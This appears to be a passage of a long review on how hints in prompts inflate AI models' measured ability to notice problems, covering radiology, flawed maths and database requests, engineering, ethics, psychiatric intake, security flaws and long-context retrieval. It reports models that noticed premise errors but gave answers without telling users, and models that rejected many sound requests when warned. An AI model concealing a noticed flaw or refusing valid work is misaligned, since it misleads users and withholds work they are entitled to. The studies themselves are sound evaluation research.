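A question that names a finding directs the model to look for it and implies that the rest of the image matters less. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short radiology texts that each described a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

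Shin then adapted the experiment in which radiologists had missed a gorilla. He pasted a yellow star onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". That wording is a strong hint, so the experiment doesn't show how often GPT-4o would mention the star in an ordinary description.

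In another condition, Shin told the models to report only the nodule, and none of them mentioned anything else. There, the models could fairly be said to have done what they were told. That explanation is less convincing for the work-up, because a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule would certainly want to hear that the patient's lung is collapsing. Shin points out that the radiologists who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction.

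He tested a remedy that takes little extra work. In 24 scenarios, a separate process reviewed the case with an open-ended request and restored every finding that the first answer had left out. A hospital that follows Wang and Li's advice and asks yes-or-no questions could end with a similar open-ended request, though it would have to check how many false alarms this causes.

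## Do models point out problems that nobody has mentioned?

Sometimes the problem a model should point out is in the user's own request. Someone may ask for a total from figures that contradict each other, or ask why a treatment works when it doesn't. Researchers call this a flawed premise. A model that answers such a question without mentioning the flaw has missed the problem, even if its arithmetic is correct.

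### The same problems with and without a warning

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave 15 models 1,200 flawed maths problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition questions. Each model got every problem twice, once with no warning and once with this instruction at the end: "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering." A further sentence asked the model to report any errors it found.

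The researchers started from sound problems and had GPT-4.1 add one of four kinds of flaw:

- A statement that contradicts another one, such as two different prices per minute for the same phone call.
- A statement that contradicts what follows from the others. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, and also uses 182 yards, which is half.
- A mistake in a half-finished solution that the model has to complete.
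- A mistake in a finished solution, followed by a question about a different step.

OpenAI's o3-mini graded the replies. It counted a hit if the reply identified and explained the flaw, even if the reply then gave an answer.

| Model | Flaws reported, no warning | Flaws reported, told to check | Hint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 28 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 40 points |
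| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 45 points |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 46 points |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 70 points |
| Average of all 15 models | 25.6% | 66.3% | 41 points |

Of the 15 models, o4-mini ranked last without the warning and second with it. A buyer who looked only at the scores with the warning could therefore have picked the model least likely to object unprompted. By contrast, giving medical students answer options mostly doesn't change how they rank.

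The instruction told the models both to look for errors and to report them. For o4-mini, being told to report them may have mattered more. In one problem, the number of students on a campus doubles every month from January to May, which makes five doublings, but the text uses 2³. o4-mini's reasoning mentioned a possible mix-up, but its answer used 2³ and didn't mention the discrepancy. DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth over the yarn problem for many paragraphs, correctly concluded that the two figures conflict, and then gave a total without telling the user about the conflict. Li and colleagues suspect that some reasoning models score so low without the warning because they notice errors but don't report them. Their paper shows only a couple of such cases, so we can't tell how much of the 70 points comes from this.

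A model can also correct a flaw silently. One half-finished solution lists a 20% discount on $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the right figure, $15, and reached the correct total, but it never mentioned the error, so its reply counted as a miss. That scoring is fair in a test of whether models report errors, although this user still got the right answer.

The models were also better at finding some types of flaws than others. Without a warning, DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55% of the direct contradictions, while all the models were worst at reporting mistakes in half-finished solutions. DeepSeek-V3's reporting rate across all types of flaws fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

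The study's one large gap is that it didn't count how often a model told to look for errors would object to a sound problem. The models also solved the original, sound problems, but the researchers used those replies only to compare their length.

### What a warning does to sound requests

In October 2026, some of the same researchers filled this gap with *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on requests to a database. The user asks a question in English, and the model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The test has 1,800 sound requests and a flawed version of each. In one flawed request, the user asks about the "person with id 5", but the database doesn't make clear who counts as a person, and a model may assume, without saying so, that the user means an actor.

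Each model received every request with each of three prompts. The first just asked for the query. The second added that the question might contain errors and that the model must assess its validity. The third stated that the question was logically flawed, which was true for only half of the requests.

| Model | Flaws caught, no warning | Flaws caught, "may contain errors" | Sound requests rejected, "may contain errors" | Flaws caught, told it is flawed | Sound requests rejected, told it is flawed |
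|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 67% | 13% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42% | 90% | 56% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 42% | 72% | 9% | 93% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 1% | 92% | 30% |
| Average of all 16 models | 32% | 67% | 17% | 93% | 68% |

"Rejected" here means that the model called the request invalid. Some models then wrote the query anyway.

Without a warning, newer models point out more of the flaws than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pointed out 26% and GPT-6.1-Sol 42%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 pointed out 28% and Opus 5.5 49%. But even Opus 5.5, the best of the 16 models, failed to point out about half of them.

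The mild warning clearly helped some models detect flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 43 points while rejecting only 1% of the sound requests. DeepSeek V3.2 gained more, but it also rejected over half of the sound requests, so a large part of its gain came from a general tendency to object.

The strong warning did little to help the models tell flawed requests from valid ones. Compared with the mild warning, it led them to call 22,131 more requests invalid, but only 34% of those were flawed. About 27% of the requests the models had accepted under the mild warning were flawed, so objecting to those at random would have been almost as accurate. The 93% average mostly measures how readily models agree with a user who says something is wrong.

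Half of the requests in the test were flawed, which is presumably far more than in an ordinary office. If one request in 20 were flawed, and a model caught flaws and raised false alarms at the average rates under the mild warning, only about 17% of its objections would be correct. But some of the false alarms may be justified, because the researchers assumed that the original requests were sound, and a few of those could be ambiguous too.

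Small models can do worse, barely distinguishing flawed questions from sound ones even when told to check for false assumptions. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) used Reddit questions, about a quarter of which assume something false. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the false assumptions. When told to check for them, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions. If a quarter of all questions are flawed, only about 30% of its challenges would be right, compared with 25% if it challenged questions at random.

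The model had somewhat better information than its answers showed. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, recorded as it read the questions. The classifier scored 0.73 at separating false assumptions from sound ones, compared with 0.65 for asking the model directly. Guessing would score 0.5.

### Finding the flaw and answering anyway

The results are far better in engineering. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other differs in a single figure or assumption that makes it physically impossible. The prompt contained no warning, but each reply had to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Older and smaller models did badly. Opus 4.8 rejected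 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. False alarms were rare except from gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the solvable problems because it found them too hard to compute by hand.

Models failed in different ways on a problem about a loaded beam. The beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the figures imply that its left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows this end moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the rest and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 considered the reading but wrongly took it as proof that the end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading without questioning it.

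Fable 5.1's reply was typical of the newer models that fell short of a perfect score. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected problem instead. An engineer who reads the whole reply would learn about the flaw, so these replies count as unaided detection as defined here. They would count as misses if the reply went to software that reads only the status, because it would pass on the numbers as a solution.

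Whether models point out a problem also depends on the status labels they can choose from. Yang and Wang later retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but still didn't tell the models to check. Opus 5 went from 12 rejections to 30, Opus 4.8 from 9 to 30, and Sonnet 5 from none to 15 of the 16 problems it completed in both formats. Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected 27, also reached 30. An answer form can therefore be a strong hint even if the question contains none. With the new form, however, three of the four models solved fewer of the solvable problems. Sonnet 5.5, for instance, fell from 29 to 25.

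Opus 5's starting figure of 12 comes from a single run, and single runs can be unreliable. In three runs with the same prompt a day or two earlier, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29. Yang and Wang can't say whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers vary that much.

The best models catch every impossible beam but only half of the flawed database requests, probably mainly because the flaws are of different kinds. Working through an impossible mechanics problem produces a number that conflicts with the text, but a vague request contains no such conflict. The database results fit this explanation. With the mild warning, models caught 97% of requests that contradicted themselves, but only 24% of ambiguous ones and 19% of those with an unclear aim. When models missed a flaw without any warning, they had usually filled the gap with their own assumption. In some of those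 cases, the user may want a sensible guess.

Other recent tests fall between these extremes:

- In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 dealt correctly with 65.7% of questions about quantum computing that assume something false, compared with 79.7% of ordinary open-ended questions.
- In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models detected an average of 51.5% of the flawed premises in requests for recommendations. Once a model had detected a flaw, it usually located it correctly and responded sensibly.
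- In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 flagged 36% of the false premises in questions about the news.

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the flaws differ in kind and recognizing some of them requires knowledge that a model may lack. For example, a model can't recognize a false claim about a quantum algorithm if it never learned what the algorithm can do.

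### Telling the model that its job is to find errors

Many studies of error detection don't test whether models point out errors without being asked. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, inserted 397 errors into 100 reports and left another 20 unchanged. Their prompt told each model to review the reports for errors and listed the types, including wrong numbers, missing words, and conclusions that contradict the findings. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors. The four models together raised one false alarm in 80 checks of error-free reports, so they weren't simply flagging every report.

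Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested models on real errors from a hospital's records. They told the models that finding errors was their core task, listed five types of error, asked them to check each report sentence by sentence, and refined the prompt on 100 of the test reports. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in the main test. On a separate set, in which half of the reports had errors, it found 83% with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Two senior radiologists found an average of 78% on that set, with a false-alarm rate of 0%. The main weakness is that the researchers used models such as DeepSeek-R1 to help find errors for the answer key. A senior radiologist checked the key, but it may be missing errors that these models tend to overlook.

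These scores are fair for a proofreading tool, which would get the same instructions in use, but they are a poor guide to what a model will do with another task. A model summarising a report for a patient, for example, may not mention that the text says "left kidney" in one place and "right kidney" in another. Neither study tested this. The difference could be large, because when Fox and colleagues told a model to report omissions in clinical notes, it caught about twice as many as when the prompt didn't mention them.

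The radiologists also knew that they were looking for errors, so the 78% is a hinted score as well. Every error in the hospital's records came from a radiologist's routine work, which means that someone had overlooked each one at least once. Programmers' tests of whether a model can find a bug raise the same issue, and also the question of how much code the model has to search.

### Picking out what matters morally

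Ethics has no answer key for what a person ought to notice, so *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) relied on lay people to compare answers. Six models and a group of ordinary people read short stories about someone facing a decision. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action, and named further information that might matter. In each of two experiments, almost 600 lay assessors then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point.

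The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. Four of the six models were significantly better than the lay respondents at identifying the morally relevant features, and the other two did about as well as the respondents. No model did significantly worse than the respondents on any of the five tasks.

One of these vignettes is about Emma, who reviews technology online. A company sends her a product that she finds "subpar and potentially harmful to users", and she has to choose between criticising it publicly and staying silent to protect her relationship with the company. The vignette contains nearly all the relevant details and almost no irrelevant ones.

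Kilov and colleagues describe five editing moves that produce a story like this. The writer keeps only facts whose moral importance is obvious, describes them in loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and frames the story as a dilemma that ends in a question. The writer also removes irrelevant details that might catch the eye, such as the weather. Finally, readers expect a writer to mention only what matters, so they treat whatever is left as important. Several of these moves also make written patient cases easier to diagnose.

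For the second experiment, the researchers took unpublished stories and had GPT-4o remove the loaded words and add irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then chose 12 of them. In one, a cat rescue volunteer named Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. The story also mentions recent rain, a passing train and barking dogs, but it never uses the word "neglect".

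This time, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) were significantly worse than the lay respondents at picking out the morally relevant features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were about level with the respondents. The change was moderate. The published estimates imply that assessors would prefer Claude's list to the lay respondents' about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

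Kilov and colleagues suggest that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the writer has already picked out what matters. That may well be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two experiments used different stories, and only 12 each. The published vignettes may also have been in the models' training data, while the new stories could not have been, so the experiments may have differed in prior exposure as well as in editing.

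The new stories also contain distractions. One describes a gay man whose dying grandmother has blue hair, though neither fact bears on whether to switch off her life support. Models may lose points on such a story because of the added details rather than the missing hints, just as they lost points when researchers added irrelevant sentences to medical exam questions.

The human answers also changed between the experiments. Different people wrote them each time, and the researchers selected the best one for each story. If the second group wrote better answers, the models would look worse even if they hadn't changed. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the lay respondents. Either their training gave them no advantage on these stories, or the assessors couldn't recognise that advantage. A cleaner test would give the same models an edited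 and an unedited version of the same story.

Even the second experiment prompted models to look for moral issues. Under its instructions, they were to answer questions about the moral aspects of a story and list up to five morally relevant features. Most of the stories still ended with a question about what the person should do. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model would detect a problem unaided, for example by mentioning the children if the cat rescue asked it to turn Ethan's notes into a report on the home's suitability for a cat.

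### Hearing about a danger and acting on it

Patients often mention a danger without knowing that it is one. In an example from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), a patient asks for help with anxiety and happens to mention taking ibuprofen. Some common antidepressants raise the risk of internal bleeding when combined with ibuprofen, and a good answer would warn about this. Medical experts confirmed 211 distinct questions of this kind. GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models tested on them, answering 53% correctly, while GPT-4o answered 15% correctly.

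These scores don't measure how often models miss dangers in practice, because the researchers kept a question only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed it. When both succeeded, the researchers had a model write a harder version. The scores do show that even the best of these models got many questions wrong that other models had failed.

A model may also draw out the important fact and then do nothing with it. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o conduct ten first interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. Each patient's case contained a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm, which the patient was reluctant to disclose unless the interviewer asked directly and carefully. In six of the ten interviews, the patient disclosed something worrying and GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging it.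 In one, the patient gave an evasive answer about feeling tired of everything, and GPT-4o next asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer from the same simulated patient pursued the subject for six turns.

| | GPT-4o | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts present in the case that came out in the interview | 22 of 25 | 7 of 18 |
| Interviews in which the safety concern was identifiable | 9 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
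| Of those, interviews that also established important details about it | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

GPT-4o looks much better than the clinicians if we count only the facts that came out. But its interviews both revealed the concern and established what it meant in 3 of 10 cases, compared with 2 of 6 for the clinicians, which is no real difference in so small a sample. The clinicians also had only 20 minutes, while intakes at their hospital routinely take more than an hour. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might follow up more often. Every case contained a safety concern, so the study can't show how often GPT-4o or the clinicians would raise one without cause.

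The "9 of 10" needs a further qualification, because GPT-4o found those safety concerns when it was asked to look for them. Shi and colleagues scored each interview by having the model read the transcript afterwards and fill in a form, which included a question about safety concerns. During the interviews, without that question to prompt it, the same model usually changed the subject.

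## How much does it help to be told where to look?

A security flaw often takes up only a few lines in a program with thousands of files. A tester can give a model the whole program, a single file, or just the faulty function (a block of code that does one job), so software is a good place to measure how much a hint about location helps. Two security companies ran such tests in April 2026 and drew opposite conclusions, although their results mostly agree.

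They were arguing about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7 and made available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in critical software. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Two of the flaws Anthropic showcased had gone unnoticed for 17 years in FreeBSD and 27 years in OpenBSD, both operating systems whose code anyone can read.

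### The faulty function alone

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that much cheaper models can do much of the same analysis. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws. For the FreeBSD test, AISLE gave eight models only the faulty function, told them what it does and which of its inputs comes from outside, and asked them to check it for security flaws. The flaw is a buffer overflow, meaning the program can write more data into a space than fits there. All eight models found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

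The models did not have to search, and the request suggested that there was a flaw to find. After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in every run on the faulty version, but only GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired version all three times. Qwen3 32B cleared it twice, Codestral once, and the other three models never did. Across all runs, the hit rate was 100% and the false-alarm rate was 67%.

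The models' explanations identified the real error, so their hits didn't come just from a habit of saying yes. But three of the six gave the same verdict on both versions every time, so a user couldn't have used those verdicts to tell which version was faulty. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Most of them, including GPT-OSS-120b, called it vulnerable.

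Knowing the location was also not enough for the OpenBSD flaw, a subtler error in how the code compares numbers. Fort even told the models which kind of arithmetic behaviour to consider, but only one of eight worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had easily found the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code secure.

In Fort's tests, the models received the faulty function directly, often with further hints. Fort calls their performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan of a whole codebase.

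### The whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) put part of the search back in. Semgrep also sells security tools, in its case software that scans code. It told each model to find the vulnerability, once with the complete file and once with the faulty function alone, and ran each test eight times. The table counts the runs in which four of the models gave the FreeBSD flaw as their main finding and explained its mechanism:

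| Model | Whole file | Faulty function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Together, the four models went from 2 successful runs out of 32 to 22, a hint gain of about 63 points.

A run should count as a success only if the model explains the mechanism. In the second test, the model sees only one function, so it can hardly name the wrong one. If naming the right function were enough, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gone from 0 successes to 8, although it didn't explain the mechanism in any of its 16 runs.

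The score of 0 for Claude Opus 4.6 slightly understates what it found. In seven of its eight whole-file runs, it got to the right function after presenting a different problem. Someone who acted only on the main finding would have missed the flaw, though a reader of the whole reply could have followed it up. On the OpenBSD file, it never mentioned the right function as a candidate. When given only that function, it identified at least two of the flaw's three conditions in all eight runs.

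Semgrep concluded that none of the models can find these flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That is too strong, since GPT-5.4 twice found the FreeBSD mechanism when given the whole file. But the whole file was already a generous hint, because someone who knew the answer had picked it out of an entire operating system. Asking for "the vulnerability" also implies that there is one. Semgrep didn't test a repaired version, so its results can't show how often the models would have reported flaws in sound code.

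The two companies' results on FreeBSD are consistent. Most models recognise the flaw when given only the faulty function, but most miss it when given the whole file.

### Can software do the narrowing?

Fort answers the obvious objection by arguing that software can point a model to the right function, so a person doesn't have to. He says Anthropic's own system ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, had Mythos scan them, and checked suspected flaws by running the program. Such help isn't a hint if the same software is part of the product, but AISLE's test did give a hint, because the person who chose the function already knew where the flaw was.

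AISLE later published a simple pipeline that narrows the search itself, and reported that cheap models had rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with it. This answers part of the objection. However, AISLE didn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and a system that checks every function in turn can raise many false alarms.

A study from November 2026 allows a larger comparison, although its authors didn't make it themselves. Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses*, tested an agent based on Claude on 108 known flaws in 19 programs. In one run, the agent had to search all of a program's code. In another, it received the files that contained the flaws, but no information about which function was faulty or what was wrong with it. These are the cases in which the agent reported a flaw in the right function, grouped by the length of the faulty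 file:

| Length of the faulty file | Cases | Searching all the code | Given the right files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 lines | 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 500 to 1,499 lines | 28 | 8 | 21 |
| 1,500 to 4,999 lines | 40 | 7 | 34 |
| 5,000 lines or more | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| All cases, including two of unknown length | 108 | 22 | 80 |

Giving the agent the right files raised its score from 20% to 74%. In very long files, it still missed almost half of the faulty functions because it had thousands of lines to search.

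When the agent had to search everything, its main problem was how little it read. It opened around 12 to 17 files whatever the size of the program, which was about half of the source files in the smallest programs and 0.2% in the largest. It named the right function for 8 of the 10 flaws in the smallest programs, 14 of the 83 in medium-sized ones, and none of the 15 in the largest.

Opening the wrong files can't be the whole explanation, though. The agent reported something in the right file in 57 of the 108 cases, but it named the right function in only 22 of those, or 39%. When it was given only the right files, it named the right function 74% of the time, probably because it read them more closely.

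A report about the right function can still describe the wrong flaw, so three language models judged whether the agent had found the real cause. On average they accepted about 12 of the 22 reports from the full search and about 48 of those from the run given the right files. Counting only accepted reports, the gain from the hint is about 34 points instead of 54. These figures are rough because the agent ran only once under each condition. The flaws are public and mostly several years old, so the model may have seen many of them in training.

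Kawakoya and colleagues mainly wanted to narrow the search with software, so their results also bear on Fort's argument. They wrote a program that ranks functions by features typical of past flaws, such as a loop that reads outside data without checking its length. The top 22% of functions contained 63% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who read only those would have much less to read but would miss more than a third of the faulty functions.

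The agent gained less from this idea than one might expect from the ranking. With instructions based on the same research, including a list of typical flaw patterns, it named the right function in 35 cases instead of 22. The judges accepted about 13 of those reports as identifying the real cause, hardly more than before. This result comes from one method and one agent, and AISLE's pipeline may do better. But it shows that a person who knows the answer can narrow the search far more than software necessarily can, and that a test that starts from the right file gives the software credit for narrowing the search, which it may not do itself.

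### Benchmarks with several levels of information

Some security benchmarks test agents with increasing amounts of information about a flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which companies had paid the people who reported them. With no information, an agent had to find a flaw and trigger it to prove it existed. An automatic check could then confirm that the same attack failed on a repaired version, which keeps most false alarms from counting as successes. With the full report, the agent only had to trigger the flaw described there.

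The eight agents, all built on models from 2025 or earlier, succeeded on 0% to 12.5% of the tasks without information and on 32.5% to 67.5% with the report. OpenAI's Codex with o3 was the best without information but only fourth with the report. An agent built on GPT-4.1 succeeded on no tasks without information but came third with the report. Each success changes a score by 2.5 points, so the order among the weakest agents is not very reliable. The report task also supplied a checking program and any other details needed, so the gap is somewhat larger than the gain from the description alone.

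Between these extremes, Zhang and colleagues told the agents only the type of weakness, such as a missing check on who may delete a project. This nearly doubled the total rewards the agents would have earned, from $9,700 to $18,705. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 types of weakness, so an agent could in principle work through all of them without help. Whether that is worthwhile would depend on the extra cost and the false alarms.

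In *CVE-Bench* (2025), agents succeeded on up to 13% of web applications without a description of the flaw and up to 25% with one. But a description can also make a task harder, because it removes the choice of target. AutoGPT, one of the three agents, was an exception to the overall gain because, without a description, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described.

Confusion most often arises when a benchmark's main setting already includes a description of the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) has four levels. At the lowest, the agent receives only the code. The main level adds a description that can include the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The third level adds material from a known demonstration of the flaw, and the fourth adds the repair itself.

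*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats the main level as the most realistic one, because a developer who handles bug reports has both the code and a description, so the description is not a hint for that job. But *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a CyberGym score of 84.5%, for Claude Code running GLM-5.3, to support the claim that coding agents are "already strong vulnerability detectors". If the score comes from the main level, as the wording suggests, it shows that the agent can reproduce a flaw that someone else has found and described.

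Even a test of "end-to-end" detection can include a description of the flaw. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program and the title and text of a published security warning, then asked them to locate the flaw. Even with this strong hint, the best of nine agents found 7 of the 31 hardest cases (22.6%). Differences between the tasks may explain why scores are higher on CyberGym. VulnGym agents had to identify both where outside data enters the program and where it does harm, each to within five lines. They could read the code but not run it, so they couldn't check their suspicions as CyberGym agents can. The warnings were also published after the models were trained.

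Newer benchmarks make the levels more explicit. The web tasks in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) first provide only a site's address, then also identify the vulnerable pages, and then the type of each flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) adds the discovery step that CyberGym's main setting leaves out, and covers 920 past flaws from 139 projects.

### Flaws that nobody had found before

The clearest evidence that AI systems can find flaws without a location hint comes from real software, where no tester knew the answer in advance. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and Mythos had found 271 of them. By Fort's count, AISLE's system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

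These systems look for flaws because someone has told them to. What they find is therefore weak evidence of what a model would mention during another task, such as adding a button to a web page. The same is true of the models that proofread radiology reports.

The finds also can't be turned into a hit rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed. Comparisons between systems depend heavily on which one searched first. Several AI tools, including AISLE's, had already searched curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and its developers had fixed flaws that those tools found. Mythos then found only one flaw, of low severity, and curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the publicity around the model a marketing stunt. The Firefox result makes Mythos hard to dismiss, but the number of flaws a model finds also depends on the software it searches.

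To measure a hit rate, testers need programs with known flaws, and they have to avoid giving those flaws away. Among the tests here, Kawakoya and colleagues' full search comes closest to doing this. Its 20% hit rate is for an agent built on a model from early 2026. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, given how much newer models have improved at other programming tasks.

### Questions that share words with the answer

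In tests of reading long documents, the question often reveals where to look. The usual test hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. If the sentence gives the secret code of the river, the question is "What is the secret code of the river?" A person could answer it by searching the text for "river", without understanding the rest of it.

NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes this help. It hides a sentence about a character among passages from books and tests whether a model can identify the character from a question that shares no keywords with the sentence. For example, the hidden sentence is that Stuart "has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to connect the two through the fact that brandade contains fish.

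Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues ran the test on two Claude models in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 94.7% of the questions correctly when the text was 250 tokens long, about a page, and 45.6% when it was 32,000 tokens long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 81.2% to 32.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always make the connection when it had little else to read, so most of its 49-point drop must come from having to search the longer text. Giving a model a short text helps it in the same way as giving it only the faulty function does in a test with software.

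Pal and colleagues then tried to make the search easier by telling the model which categories of information to look for. They derived the categories from the keywords that the test's designers had used to write the hidden sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the long texts rose from 45.6% to 49.9%, and to 52.4% when they also labelled the matching passages. When the labels came instead from an ordinary language-processing program built without information about the test, the score was 47.9%. Even labels based on inside knowledge of the test recovered only a small part of the loss.

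Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% with texts of 4,000 tokens and 4.0% with 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task at the same lengths, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

The strongest models have largely overcome the problem, at least in one version of the test. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and had models cite the lines that supported their answers. In one setting, they also hid a second sentence that supplied the missing piece of general knowledge. In that setting, Gemini 3 Flash cited the original hidden sentence 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%, compared with 78.5% for GLM-5.2, 64.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. The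 second sentence may have made the search easier by repeating some of the question's wording, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original test.

On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, simply asking for citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points but didn't help GPT-OSS-120B. Such a request isn't a hint, because any user can add it without knowing the answer.

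### Is the length of the text the problem?

The length of a text may matter less than whether the question singles out the right sentence. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid the sentence about the river's code in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters gave the right code at least 96% of the time when the filler was neutral, such as random words or numbers. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of similar sentences about other codes, some of which gave a different code for the river.

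The second result understates the models' ability, because when a text gives two codes for the river, the model cannot tell which one the tester considers correct. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate these cases from the others, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% as long as no other sentence gave a code for the river, even when many sentences had the same form. So even very small models can find a sentence in a long text if the question repeats words from it that occur nowhere else in the text.

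NoLiMa removes those words, and ordinary book passages are then enough to make a much larger model miss the sentence half the time, probably because many passages now seem about as relevant to the question as the right one. The two tests also differ in other ways. For example, NoLiMa's questions require some reasoning, while Liu's don't.

Search software has the same difficulty, which limits how much text it can rule out for a model. Banerjee and colleagues used a common method that ranks passages by how similar their meaning is to the question's. For NoLiMa questions that need the extra step of reasoning, the software had to return about 202,000 of a million characters to be sure of including all the evidence. It had to return far fewer when the question was more direct, for example when it mentioned fish-based meals instead of brandade.

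They found a similar problem with 50 questions about news, each of which needed two to four facts from different articles. When the software picked ten passages from a collection of 609 articles, it found at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly with these passages, and 86% when it received all the right articles mixed with 20 others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 48% and 82%. Supplying all the right articles is a hint, because only someone with the answer key can guarantee that they are included.

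In all these tests, the question still indicates what to look for. The question about brandade doesn't mention vegans, but it reveals that someone in the text can't eat a certain dish. A request for a dinner menu for the book's characters gives no such hint, and a model that scores 99% on NoLiMa might still include fish for Stuart.

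## When does a hinted score predict performance in use?

A hinted score is the right one to use when the model's users will supply the same hint, as a doctor does when asking for a second opinion on a nodule.

### What hinted questions are good for

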